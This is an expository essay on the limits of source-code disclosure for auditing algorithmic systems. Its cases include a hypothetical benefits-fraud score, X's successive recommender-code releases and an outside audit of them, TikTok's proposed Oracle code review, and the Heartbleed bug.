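# Why Source Code Disclosure Does Not Reveal How an Algorithm Behaves, and How Such Systems Can Be Audited

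## Source code, audits and the argument for disclosure

Source code is the human-readable text in which programmers write a computer's instructions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) lists counting votes, approving loans, choosing taxpayers for audit and granting visas among the decisions that organisations have handed to computer programs. The people affected usually cannot see how a program reached its result. A common proposal is that the organisation should publish the source code, or at least show it to a regulator or a court. This proposal assumes that someone who can read the code can tell how the system behaves, and can then hold the people who run it to account.

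### A benefits-fraud score

A hypothetical welfare office pays housing benefit to 100,000 households and has enough investigators to visit 2,000 a year. It buys software that gives every claim a fraud score, and investigators visit the households whose scores pass a threshold. Automated benefits decisions also exist in practice. Kroll and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks's criticism of several US states that tried to automate welfare eligibility, and legal scholar Danielle Citron's account of systemic errors in automated decisions on federal benefits.

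Suppose the software computes the score in about the simplest way possible, as a weighted sum:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each *x* is a fact about the claim, such as how many times the household moved in the past two years or how many forms it returned late. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that fact counts. If *s* exceeds the threshold *t*, the household goes on the investigators' list.

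The source code for all this might fill a page. It fetches the facts, multiplies, adds and compares. The model weights are in a separate file of numbers that no programmer wrote. A machine-learning model acquires them in training, a procedure that runs through old claims that investigators have already marked as honest or fraudulent (the training data) and adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups as well as they can. The threshold is in the configuration, the settings that a program receives when it runs.

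The same source code can produce different decisions when the model's weights or threshold change. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to a household's score for each move and 0.5 for each late form. A household that has moved three times and returned one form late scores 3 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so an investigator calls. If retraining the model on another year's cases lowers the weight for a move to 0.1, the score drops to 0.8 and nobody calls. Keeping the old weights and raising the threshold to 1.2 would also prevent the call.

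The welfare office is the operator, the organisation that runs the service and decides how to use it, and the software company is the provider. The service is everything that produces what the household experiences: the score, the address database behind it, the letters and the investigator's visit. Kroll and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a well-defined set of steps, here the sum and the comparison, and note that other scholars use it for the whole process, including human choices. The narrow sense is more useful for asking what a published program reveals.

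An audit is an examination of a system against a stated standard by someone able to report unfavourable results. The standard might be a law against ethnic discrimination, or the welfare office's own promise to treat tenants and homeowners alike. A review that the provider's staff carry out and the provider can suppress does not qualify. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the field's use of the word to financial accounting and to the field experiments with which US government economists measured racial discrimination in housing in the 1970s. Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The office is accountable if a tribunal can demand its reasons and overturn its decisions, whether or not anyone has read the code.

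### What keeps people from knowing

A system is opaque when someone who needs to know how it behaves cannot find out. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the nature of the systems themselves.

The fraud score can be opaque in all of these ways at once. The provider may keep its code as a trade secret. A claimant who obtains the code may be unable to read it. Even a statistician who has the code, the weights and every fact about the household may find nothing that a person would recognise as a reason, because training adjusts all the weights together to minimise errors. Publishing the source code removes some of the secrecy, but many claimants still won't be able to read it, and the weights will be just as hard to interpret.

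Almost all the code that runs Wikipedia is open, and so is most of the data, including the machine-learning classifiers that sort good edits from bad ones. Developers discuss their designs in public forums, where volunteers question them. Yet Geiger (2017), in *New article about algorithmic systems in Wikipedia*, reports from years of ethnographic work there that newcomers can still find the automated systems as opaque as any bureaucracy. Knowing how to code is not enough, because newcomers must also learn how code operates in Wikipedia's particular culture, which takes time, confidence and expertise. Even Geiger, a long-time contributor, finds the amount of openness overwhelming. This is one observer's account of one community, and it does not count how many newcomers give up. Still, Wikipedia's developers want outsiders to understand their systems, which cannot be said of most companies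 under pressure to disclose.

### Transparency of the algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel asks what an expert with full access to a system may still not understand about it. To answer this, she distinguishes between functional, structural and run transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Anyone who knows that the fraud score is a weighted sum with a threshold, and knows the weights, has it. Programs written by hand can lack it too. Creel gives the example of climate models, which are built up gradually and whose programmers add local fixes that have no theoretical basis but make the parts work together. After enough of these fixes, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm described in its documentation.

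Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. For Creel, this requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result, not just being able to read it. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same mathematical function with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had been unaware of, even though the packages were widely used. The cosmologists knew the mathematics, but the errors were in how it had been translated into code.

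Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with its actual hardware and input data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the telescope's software would not reveal that this had happened. Creel also discusses the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which often draw on the number of prior arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the bias enters through the data and cannot be found in the algorithm or the code.

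Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others, whereas earlier philosophers expected one to lead to another. For example, the office could publish the fraud score's full formula and weights while a programming error counts late forms twice for every claim transferred from an older database. Even if the office fixed that error, the address register might still record a move whenever a landlord renumbers the flats. Source code can reveal the programming error but not the register's errors. It also helps explain the formula if a person wrote the rule. But Kroll and colleagues point out that if a model learned the rule, the code shows the learning method and not the resulting rule.

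### The case for disclosure

Compelled disclosure has a precedent in the airline business. American Airlines and IBM built SABRE, a reservation system that went into service in 1960 and was used by travel agents across the United States by the mid-1970s. It listed the flights of many airlines. American's employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when a better one was listed lower, and a group at the company began choosing sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights, which they called "screen science". Competitors and travel agents also noticed, and antitrust investigations followed. Sandvig and colleagues recount that the airline's president, Robert Crandall, openly told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered every such system to give anyone who asked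 the criteria it currently used to order flights, the weight of each criterion, and the specifications given to the programmers.

The order was well drafted. It covered the weights as well as the instructions, specified the *current* criteria, and applied to a sorting rule that people had written and could explain.

Disclosure is very useful for rules of that sort. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, the philosopher Paul de Laat (2017) starts from total transparency and considers four objections to it: that it exposes private data, invites people to game the system, takes away companies' competitive edge, and yields little insight because the algorithms are too hard to interpret. He sees none of these as a problem for sites that rank hotels or restaurants by their customers' reviews. The formula is a weighted sum that anyone can follow, and the ratings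 are meant for the public anyway. A hotelier who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms, so this kind of gaming is desirable, and travellers have more reason to trust a ranking whose workings they can check.

Code can also settle some questions outright. According to Kroll and colleagues, reading a program can establish what kinds of data it takes in, what kinds of output it can produce and where it treats some inputs differently from others. If the complete fraud-score program never fetches a claimant's nationality, then nationality is not one of its inputs, and the next question is whether postcode acts as a proxy for it. Code can also show whether favouritism is hard-coded. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman, working from outside Google, found what appeared to be fixed rules that put Google's own health pages at the top of health searches, though Google had said publicly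 that it would never use such rules. Access to the code could have confirmed whether those rules existed.

Open code lets outsiders help decide how a system changes, as well as expose wrongdoing by its operator. Geiger reports that experienced Wikipedians take part in decisions about changes to the site's automated tools. Geiger is emphatic that openness makes a difference, but also asks for whom it makes a difference.

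Advocates also expect disclosure to deter operators from writing rules they could not defend publicly. This is plausible, but it is an inference and not a measured effect, and the SABRE case suggests two limits. Crandall was willing to defend his rule before Congress, so publicity alone would not have stopped him. Deterrence also works only on rules that somebody has to write down, and a fraud score can pick up a prejudice from old case files without a programmer writing it into the code.

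### Seven premises

To get from published code to an accountable operator, the argument for disclosure needs all of the following:

1. The release contains everything that decides outcomes. For the fraud score that means the weights and the threshold as well as the page of instructions.
2. A competent reader can work out the behaviour from the release.
3. The program, and not what people feed into it, fixes the behaviour. A faulty address register would break this premise.
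4. The behaviour lasts from audit to use. The office must not retrain the model or move the threshold the week after the auditors leave.
5. The disclosed program is the whole service, with no second program that removes households from the list or adds them to it.
6. The disclosed program is the one that runs on the office's machines.
7. Whoever knows the behaviour can hold the operator to account.

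Advocates seldom spell out these premises, and some sound too obvious to mention. But they are separate claims, and a system can satisfy any six and fail the remaining one. The conclusion follows if all seven hold. If one fails, the code may still be well worth having, but somebody must supply what is missing by other means, such as a copy of the weights, a test on real cases, a record of changes, or a court with the power to order a remedy.

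The number of premises that hold varies by system. A hotel ranking that adds up published ratings satisfies nearly all of them. De Laat stops arguing for total transparency when he turns from such rankings to predictive models. In those models, a variable like credit-card history matters only as a sign of something else, and people may change it without changing what it indicates. For these models, he would give full access to oversight bodies but normally not to the general public. He also insists, following the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, that any call for transparency must specify what the operator should disclose and to whom, and a demand for "the algorithm" specifies neither.

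### Where the doubts came from

Much of the early doubt about disclosure came from people who study engineers at work. Helmond's *Notes from #MIT8* records a talk at MIT in May 2013 in which the anthropologist Nick Seaver argued that critics had focused too much on the secrecy of proprietary algorithms. Web companies constantly show different versions of a page to different users and keep whichever performs better. There might be ten million versions of the search engine Bing at one moment, so a researcher who studies "Bing" has to ask which one. Algorithms also adjust to each user and change over time. Seaver concluded that algorithms had no "inside" to open, and that knowing one meant understanding the setting in which people make it. In the discussion, Nancy Baym, another panellist, suggested that "the" algorithm might be 500 algorithms by 1,000 engineers.

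Seaver kept this view in his later work. *Algorithms as culture* treats algorithms as diffuse systems of people and machinery rather than the fixed procedures described in textbooks. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, he writes that many human decisions lie behind any algorithmic one, and he includes machine learning in this. He told Social Science Space (2018) that the usual definition of an algorithm as a recipe leaves out everyone who works on it. For the fraud score, this casts doubt on the premises that the behaviour lasts and that one program is the whole service. However, Seaver is describing how large web companies work, and a small office that installs a program and leaves it alone for five years may be nothing like them.

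In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues considered five methods for detecting discrimination by internet platforms. The first was the code audit, in which researchers obtain the algorithm and examine it. They judged this method "unlikely to work". The programs that affect the most people are large packages written by teams of engineers, and researchers should not expect to find a line that tests for race and then discriminates. The programs also depend so heavily on personal data that a site may never produce the same page twice. Even the result of a plain regression equation with many variables is virtually impossible to predict without entering a particular person's data. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that an algorithm and its data may produce harmful discrimination only in combination.

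Their best evidence came from Reddit, a discussion site that had published most of its code. Expert programmers read the public part of its ranking algorithm and disagreed sharply and publicly about what it did. Some of them made progress by feeding data into the code and watching the result. Reading the code was not enough, but they could run these tests only because Reddit had released it. The paper accepts that a code audit might be useful in some circumstances, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later included code audits among six inspection methods for regulators, alongside several that study a platform from outside.

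Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, published the best-known statement of this doubt about disclosure in 2016. They wrote that disclosing source code is "often neither necessary" nor sufficient to demonstrate that a process is fair. It is often unnecessary because cryptographic methods can prove that an operator applied the same rule in every case without revealing the rule. It is often insufficient because laypeople cannot read code, experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from it, and a person selected by the tax office can still wonder whether an official followed the published rule or chose them on a whim. People who repeat the claim tend to leave out "often" and to overlook that it concerns proof of fairness, which is much harder to establish than whether a program reads a given field.

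These doubts mostly concern whether disclosure yields knowledge. *Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, also questions whether knowledge yields control, noting that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. SABRE is a small example of this second problem. Competitors and travel agents had seen the bias, and Crandall had admitted it under questioning, but only a regulator with legal powers could impose a rule.

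Despite its commitment to openness, Reddit kept one component of its code, called vote fuzzing, secret because spammers who could read it would have used it to wreck the voting system. To resolve such conflicts, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale has proposed that expert third parties hold the code in escrow and examine it on the public's behalf. Sandvig and colleagues thought this would greatly improve the code audit, but not enough to make it adequate. Without such an arrangement, outsiders see only the code that the operator is willing to show them.

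## What a code release leaves out: X's recommendation system

The first premise is that a code release contains everything that decides outcomes. The fullest public test of this premise is X, formerly Twitter, which has repeatedly published code from its recommender system since March 2023. The system selects and orders posts for each user's For You timeline, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow.

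Every time someone opens the feed, the system collects some 1,500 candidate posts. A machine-learning model estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on, and the system combines the estimates into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

This is a weighted sum like the fraud score, but it uses predictions instead of facts about a claim. The result depends on two sets of numbers. The model weights turn a user's history into the probabilities *P*, and the ranking weights *w*, which X's engineers choose, set how much a predicted reply counts relative to a predicted like. Someone who knows the formula but lacks either set cannot work out which post comes first.

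### The 2023 release

Twitter put its code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 31 March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk promised that anyone interested could "determine, with reasonable accuracy," what users would probably see. A critic quoted in Fortune (2023) called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the release had code for training the ranking models but neither the trained models nor the data, which Twitter could not publish without violating its users' privacy. So nobody outside Twitter could run the system to see why it had shown a given tweet to a given person. Twitter suggested training the models on simulated data, which would teach an engineer how to build a recommender but reveal little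 about what spreads on Twitter.

Twitter also held back most of the training code for its safety classifiers, the models that detect tweets that break its policies, because it feared that people would use the code to game the system. Reddit had kept its vote fuzzing secret for the same reason. Narayanan considered Twitter's omission significant because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts silently instead of removing them.

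Narayanan considered the list of ranking weights the most important thing Twitter revealed, and it was not in the code. Engineers adjust these weights often and store them separately, so Twitter had to publish them separately too. Solomon Messing, writing for NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, reported that the weights were in a readme file, a note explaining the program. In those figures, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. Other accounts put a reply at 27 likes. Twitter had already changed the file once by the time Narayanan wrote, and a halved reply weight would explain the difference.

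The code did show that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave subscribers two to four times the reach. A higher score changes what people see, and their reactions change later scores, so the eventual gain could be less than double or more than fourfold. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

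### Reading 615,000 lines backwards

X updated this repository in July 2023 and again in September 2025, when a single commit (a recorded batch of changes) added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. The repository then contained about 615,000 lines across dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, audited it from outside the company. Such audits are rare. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, in which Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak found only one that had inspected source code directly, a study of news apps.

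Reading so much code from start to finish is impractical, and even a complete reading would miss the weights, thresholds and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead began by listing the components worth inspecting, and used X's announcements and help pages only for this step. They then started at the code that assembles the timeline and traced its connections back to each component on the list.

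At this stage they applied what they call a reachability check, setting aside any component that the pipeline serving the feed never calls. For each remaining component, they traced upstream every signal it uses until the trail either ended inside the repository or reached something missing from the release, which they call a dead end. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help find definitions and trace references across files, and checked each claim about the code themselves against one archived version.

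They also graded components by how much an outsider can learn about them:

- **Fully inspectable.** The logic and its numbers are both in the repository. X's reputation score for accounts, for instance, rescales a measure of a user's position in the follow network to a range of 0 to 100, by a formula that anyone can copy out.
- **Parameter-dependent.** The logic is there, but the values it runs with come from outside the code. A reader learns what the component does and not how strongly.
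- **Interface only.** The code calls an external service or model and uses its answer. A reader learns that something makes a decision, and what form the answer takes.
- **Opaque.** The code contains a name and nothing else.

The welfare office's fraud score would be parameter-dependent if the office published its page of instructions but withheld the weights and threshold. If the provider computed the scores on its own server and sent them to the office, the office's code would be interface only.

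### One reply on its way to a stranger's feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the grades with a single post, a reply by a user who pays for X's blue checkmark, which X now sells as part of a subscription. The viewer does not follow this user.

The reply first has to be among the candidates. A service merges about 35 sources of posts from outside the viewer's network. The code shows the merging, but configuration determines which sources run and how many posts each supplies. Several sources also query indexes that X has not released.

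Simple filters then drop the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. The code includes both the rules and the numbers, so an outsider can reconstruct this step completely.

The system then attaches information to the reply. It fetches the author's paid status from X's user database, along with a precomputed score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests. If X has switched the feature on, the system also fetches labels that Grok, X's large language model, has given the post. The code shows the system receiving these items and where they go next, but not how the outside services produced them.

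The code reveals least about ranking, the step that matters most to a post's author. A model called Navi, which also runs as an external service, predicts 15 kinds of engagement from a record that includes the author's paid status. The code multiplies the predictions by ranking weights and adds them up. The repository defines 30 such weights, all of which default to zero. Those defaults would give every post a base score of zero, so X must supply other values when the system runs. The code's limits on these values are of little help, since 22 of the 30 weights can be anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether a predicted reply raises or lowers a post's score.

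Two multipliers then reduce the score. One applies to posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow and the other to replies, and each is 0.75 by default:

$$0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$$

If X runs with these defaults, a stranger's reply keeps 0.5625 of its base score, so it needs a base score about 1.8 times as high as that of an original post by a followed account to rank equally. This reveals something about the design, but X can override both multipliers in production, and the final scores can't be calculated without the base scores, which are unknown.

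After scoring, four more filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The release includes the filters' logic but doesn't show why a post received its label. The filters are off by default, and the release doesn't show whether they are active. Finally, the system arranges the remaining posts among about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at positions fixed in the code. One module, a video carousel, belongs to a product whose code is entirely missing from the release.

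An outsider can therefore tell when the reply becomes too old to appear and where the advertisements go, but not whether the reply ranks above the post next to it.

### Dead ends and dead code

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends on the path that serves the feed. Three are parameter-dependent, six are interface only and four are opaque. These 13 dead ends in 615,000 lines of code include Navi and an alternative ranking model called Phoenix, as well as the production values of all 30 ranking weights and the switches that determine which components run. Most of the others concern Grok's labels, the measures of interest and reputation, and lists that X maintains outside the code.

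The audit also found unused code in the release. When X rebuilt the For You feed in 2025, it left three older pipelines in the repository. These files refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 code does not define. The repository's July 2023 version defines every one, with its default value, so they are leftovers, though a reader could easily mistake them for 36 more things that X was hiding. They include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, the 17 engagement weights of the old ranker, and a rule that let verified authors' posts reach strangers without the usual like or follow from somebody in the viewer's network. A journalist who searched the release for "competitor" could report that X suppresses its rivals, based on code that the released product never reaches. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have made this kind of mistake without the reachability check.

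The check follows only the pipelines that the release registers, and these may differ from what X deploys. The audit covers only published code, so Bekavac and Mayer cannot say which switches are on in production, how often a mechanism acts, or how it affects anyone's feed. They regard some of the omissions as predictable, since any large platform will protect trade secrets, and publishing every safety threshold would help people evade the rules. But outsiders cannot judge from the release whether those reasons justify a particular omission.

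### The questions it made possible

The code mostly helps outsiders ask much better questions about the system, rather than make the predictions Musk had promised. For example, the 2025 code no longer applies the explicit multipliers for paid accounts used in 2023, but it still passes the author's paid status to Navi. A researcher can now ask X to score matched posts twice, once with the paid status on and once with it off, and to share the results. Before the release, the same researcher could only have asked whether paying users get special treatment, and X could have answered with general reassurances.

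The code also contains a label for each post's political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. According to an engineer's comment beside it, the label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input in the release that uses the label, which is consistent with the comment. A switch, off by default, lets the system log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served to each identified viewer. It is unclear whether X has turned the switch on and who uses the logs.

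An internal table lists "evergreen" posts, and the 2025 code has extra channels for finding them, including one that works across national borders. These channels are all off by default. The release does not show how posts get onto the list, so a researcher would have to request that information.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that obliges very large online platforms to assess the risks they create, now gives vetted researchers a legal route to request non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their list of dead ends as a list of what to request. They add that code can complement experiments with test accounts, which may show that a feed is skewed but not whether the skew comes from the candidate sources, the ranking weights or paid status.

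Other researchers have used the code to build a working imitation of the system. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs the 2023 pipeline and focuses on the step that adds up the weighted predictions, because a platform can easily change it. This is a legitimate use of a partial release, and the researchers could not have done it without one. How closely the imitation matches X's real feed depends on the parts they had to fill in themselves.

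### Grok's judgements in place of written rules

The published code grew between 2023 and 2025 but became less informative about moderation. The 2023 system used classifiers whose architecture a reader could inspect even where Twitter withheld their weights. For abusive posts, the release included training code and eight named labels. The 2025 system can attach 13 annotations from Grok to each post, including whether it is spam, whether it is low quality, and a "slop" score. Grok makes these judgements and the code only receives the results. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of any of these terms in the release.

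A label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer point to a "safety blocklist" that includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. The list appears in files from Meta's AI agent Muse, which a third party posted online in September 2026. Publishing Grok's prompts and model weights would not fully solve the problem either. X's feed uses the labels stored for each post, but Grok may label the same post differently when an auditor runs it again. Checking a past decision would therefore also require the stored labels.

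In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it because they had already begun their audit and X's help pages still referred to the older repository. They found the 13 dead ends and 30 zeros in the September 2025 code, and the new system may not share them.

Musk had announced that the new release would contain all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, and that X would repeat the release every four weeks. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, found only one commit in the repository, dated 20 January. The repository contained the ranking formula and the model's architecture, but not the values of the ranking weights, the trained model, its training data or anything about how X ranks advertisements. X's documentation described the code as representative of the internal model apart from "specific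 scaling optimizations".

The new ranking model, also called Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. X adapted it from an openly released version of Grok. It predicts what a user will do from what that user previously liked, shared and replied to. X stated that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the inputs that engineers had designed to represent relevance. The change may well improve recommendations, and it shortens the code, but anything a reader could have learned about relevance from those features is now in model weights that X did not publish.

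*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) reported the views of three academics. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said such releases create a pretence of oversight when nobody can really use them for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, could not reproduce the system because X had published the code without the model needed to run it. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data above all, since a model that learns from biased data may stay biased whatever its designers do.

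The 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, as Narayanan explained at the time. Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the 2023 system had counted actual likes and shares, whereas the new one uses Grok's guesses about them, which overstates the change. The two systems differ in how the model arrives at its predictions and in how many written rules surround it.

In 2023, Narayanan had made a similar point to Foroughifar's about data, arguing that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. In a comment published in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a researcher applies this to politics. If angry and populist posts attract more reactions, a model that learns from reactions will favour them even if nothing in the code tells it to, just as the fraud score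 could pick up a prejudice from old case files. The researcher describes how a slant could arise but does not measure one.

### From a demonstration model to production weights

X did not keep to its four-week schedule, but it continued to publish. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the repository's guide, describes an update of 15 May that addressed part of Lazzaroni's complaint. The update included a trained "mini" version of Phoenix, about 3 gigabytes in size, and a script that runs the whole sequence from finding posts to ranking them. It also added code for placing advertisements and for Grox, a service that detects spam and sorts posts into categories. Outsiders could now run the system themselves, but they still could not infer from the small model how the production model would rank the same posts, and the guide gave the scoring formula without its weights.

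In July Musk promised to release the entire codebase, "with no exceptions", once X had finished checking it for security vulnerabilities. He said outside reviewers would confirm that the released code was the code X runs. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, was unimpressed, noting that the 2023 release had been partial despite similar promises.

The next release, on 13 August, covered the For You feed only, but it was by far the most informative yet. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in the Russian technology press, lists the production ranking weights that X included:

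| Predicted action | Ranking weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X had withheld these numbers in January "for security reasons", Engadget reported. It had published equivalent numbers in 2023 and did so again seven months after refusing, so the security risk cannot have been decisive for long.

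Changing the weights can change which post ranks first. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that the reply weight had fallen from 13.5 in the 2023 system to 5. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 20% chance of liking post B and a 0.1% chance of replying. Counting only these two actions, and weighting likes at 0.5 throughout, A scores 0.145 and B scores 0.1135 with the old reply weight, so A comes first. With the new one, A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.105, so B comes first.

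The multiplier for posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow is 0.75 in the August configuration, the same as the 2025 default that Bekavac and Mayer found in the older code. A default can therefore be a fair guide to the value used in production, though the thirty defaults of zero obviously were not. Although X had eliminated hand-engineered features, many hand-set rules remain. The system halves the score again for each further post by the same author, to no less than a quarter of its original value, and a boost can lift little-seen posts by small accounts to around the fifteenth position in the feed.

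Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said the company wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*). X also began testing a tool that lets people download a summary of the labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts. The company hopes users will be able to "answer for themselves" whether X is restricting their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). For an individual user, the tool may be more useful than the code because it shows what the system did to them.

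The August release leaves out much less than X did in 2025, but it still lacks some of what determines outcomes. It includes the code that trains and serves Phoenix, along with synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments, but not the production model's learned weights. It also omits Grox's prompts, and X has blanked out several of the cutoffs at which a label takes effect.

Many readers also misunderstood the part that X did publish, even though the weights were correct and complete and the formula was public. Within a day people were claiming that a single report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report (−234) is 468 times the size of the weight for a like (0.5). Antipov reports that X's developers added an explanation to the code on 14 August. The system multiplies each weight by the *probability* that a given viewer will take the action, not by the number of people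 who have taken it. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234.

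## Complexity: why having a program does not reveal what it does

The second premise is that a competent reader can work out a system's behaviour from the release. X's August 2026 release was a fairly easy test, since the ranking weights were public and the formula fits on one line, yet many readers got it wrong within a day. People tend to blame such failures on complexity, a word that covers three separate obstacles. A program can be too long to read. Even a short program can raise questions that no general method can answer. A program can also apply rules that nobody wrote because they came out of training. Better tools have made length much less of a problem, and careful design can often get around the lack of a general method, but learned rules are the hardest of the three obstacles.

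### TikTok's two billion lines

In August 2022 TikTok made a final offer to the US government, which feared that China could use TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or steer what they watched. Under the offer, ByteDance would keep writing the code, and the US software company Oracle would inspect it before it ran in the United States. The government rejected the offer. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it.

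David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained the refusal in a sworn declaration reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that TikTok's source code contained 2 billion lines. Newman said Zoom had 10 million lines and Windows about 50 million. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years even if the code did not change, and ByteDance was constantly changing it.

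Getting through 2 billion lines in three years means reading about 1.8 million lines a day. Nobody reads that fast, so the estimate only makes sense if most of the reading is automated.

Christopher Simkins, a former Justice Department official who testified for TikTok, called Newman's comparison "apples to oranges". Zoom and Windows are applications that run on a user's device, whereas the 2 billion lines included everything on TikTok's servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. TikTok's offer gave Oracle 180 days for the initial review, and Simkins thought this realistic because reviewers run automated scans, compare any open-source components with the public originals, and read only selected portions by hand. They use an inventory of the code's modules to decide where to look, and after the first pass they need to examine only what has changed. In Simkins's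 experience, the structure of the code matters more than its size.

Simkins, the witness who defended code review, also said the review was meant to stop anyone from covertly manipulating TikTok's recommendation algorithm, not necessarily to find out how the algorithm makes decisions. Simkins understood those decisions to depend largely on the videos and on users' behaviour.

Newman's second objection applies to a program of any size. TikTok's employees can "heat" a video, which means boosting it by hand so that more people see it. The company does this for ordinary commercial reasons, but employees could also use it to promote whatever the Chinese government wanted. A reviewer who had verified every line of code would know that the feature exists but not what employees would use it for. Simkins replied that every heating campaign has an identification number, that a separate US subsidiary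 would have to approve it, and that Oracle could audit the records. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on approvals and records rather than on reading code.

The dispute reached a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). TikTok argued that the feasibility of Oracle's review was a factual question that needed further proceedings. The judges disagreed, noting that the government accepted that standard methods could streamline the review and that it doubted only whether the result would be good enough. The court called this a matter of judgment and deferred to the government on national security. The ruling establishes that the government was entitled not to rely on such an audit, so it only weakly supports the claim that nobody can audit 2 billion lines of code.

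TikTok had stressed how complex its code was and how hard a buyer would find it to run the platform. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) also used these claims to argue that Congress could reasonably doubt that a third party would be able to monitor the platform.

By then, according to TikTok's own timeline, Oracle had already begun reviewing the app's entire source code, in July 2023. After ByteDance sold the US business in early 2026, the new owner again included code review among its safeguards. In letters released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the senator repeated the figure of 2 billion lines and asked how reviewers would tell malicious code from ordinary commercial code. He also pointed out that a more thorough review delays updates, including urgent security patches. He complained that the companies had released little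 information about how the process worked, so outsiders still cannot tell whether Newman or Simkins was right.

### Heartbleed and the limits of many eyes

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection still works, one computer can send another a short message along with its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If a computer sent 4 characters but declared 4,000, it would get back its own 4 and the next 3,996 characters in the other machine's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

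danah boyd (2016), in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, used the case to argue against relying on public code. The mistake entered OpenSSL in 2011 and nobody reported it until 2014, although hundreds of thousands of servers depended on the code and many businesses had good reason to want it secure. Everyone also agreed on what the code ought to do, which is rarely true when the question is whether a system is fair. Kroll and colleagues add that the best commercial tools for catching exactly this class of error missed it too, because its structure differed slightly from what they were built to recognise.

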